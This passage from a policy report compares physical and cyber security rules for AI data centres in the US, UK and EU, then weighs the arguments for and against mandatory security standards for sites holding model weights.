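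Private AI sites probably lose little, since the act covered federally run data centres and some run by contractors, according to Gizmodo's *US Government Reportedly Allowing Federal Data Center Rules to Expire*. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, a November study by Congress's auditors, found that only 4 of 21 covered agencies had fully met the information and physical security requirement by August, while the other 17 had met it in part. GAO wants Congress to renew the act or replace it with one that takes account of AI.

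### Duties in Britain and the European Union

Britain made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators closer government support, especially during emergencies, but no new legal duties. Since 2018, regulations have required all but the smallest cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend such duties to data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. As introduced, it allows fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, and leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

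The EU has gone further with its NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024. It covers medium-sized and large companies that provide cloud or data centre services. These companies must manage risks from staff, suppliers and the physical environment as well as from hackers. They have 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Many governments were late to write the directive into national law. The directive does not count a data centre that a company owns and runs purely for itself as a data centre service, so an AI developer's private training site could fall outside that part of the rules.

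The EU's AI Act closes some of this gap by regulating the developer. Since August 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to directly requiring companies to guard weights and the building that holds them. But "adequate" is open to interpretation, and the voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance calls for protection against insiders and non-state outsiders, which is well short of SL5.

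### Whether standards should be mandatory

A common standard would let customers, insurers and governments compare sites. Specialists currently disagree by about a full RAND level over how secure the leading AI companies are. If every operator had to pass the same tests, a bank choosing between two GPU providers would no longer have to rely on their marketing or hire its own auditor.

A mandatory minimum would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Suppose reinstalling the software on a network card between customers takes four hours. If only one provider does it, that provider loses four hours' rent each time. If the law requires it, all providers bear the cost and can include it in their prices. The faults that SemiAnalysis found at neoclouds were so basic that even a low minimum standard would have caught some of them.

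National rules might even help companies build faster. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a study from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, proposes replacing differing state and sector rules with a single federal framework, partly to remove obstacles to construction. A developer could then reuse one approved design in several states, but only if the federal rules replaced the others, which states might resist.

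Delay is a serious objection. After the rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in April 2013, US regulators took 11 months to order a physical security standard for important substations, and it came into force only in October 2015. Those two and a half years were at least three times as long as xAI took to build the first cluster at Colossus 2, even though the substation standard covered familiar equipment in an industry that already had a regulator and binding rules.

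Operators may also learn to pass audits without becoming better at stopping attackers. GAO found that nine federal agencies claimed to monitor their data centres with automated tools, but their paperwork did not always support the claim. Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional audits for recording a system's state on one day even though AI systems change constantly, and they favour automatic, continuous records. Trial attacks by skilled outsiders would also help, because a site cannot pass one with paperwork alone.

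Rules about software become outdated fastest. A requirement to install updates every month would have seemed reasonable a few years ago, but in December Britain's NCSC advised organisations to install them within hours. A standard copied from office networks could also do harm if an auditor insisted on inspection devices inside a training cluster.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by specifying results and letting operators choose the methods. The US programme for chemical plants, for example, sorted high-risk sites into four tiers and let each site decide how to meet its tier's standards. Inspectors could judge a new kind of lock or sensor without waiting for a new rule. Even so, Congress let the programme expire in July 2023.

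The objection that rules go out of date is much weaker for buildings. Advice to keep vehicles away from the walls, leave room for a second checkpoint and separate the backup power lines will still be sound in ten years. The case for mandatory rules is therefore strongest for the physical parts of a site, which NIST has left for later. The US government could make such rules a condition of the faster permits it offers to sites over 100 megawatts, so that they applied before construction began. However, many sites on private land need few federal permits, so states or Congress would have to set the rules for those.
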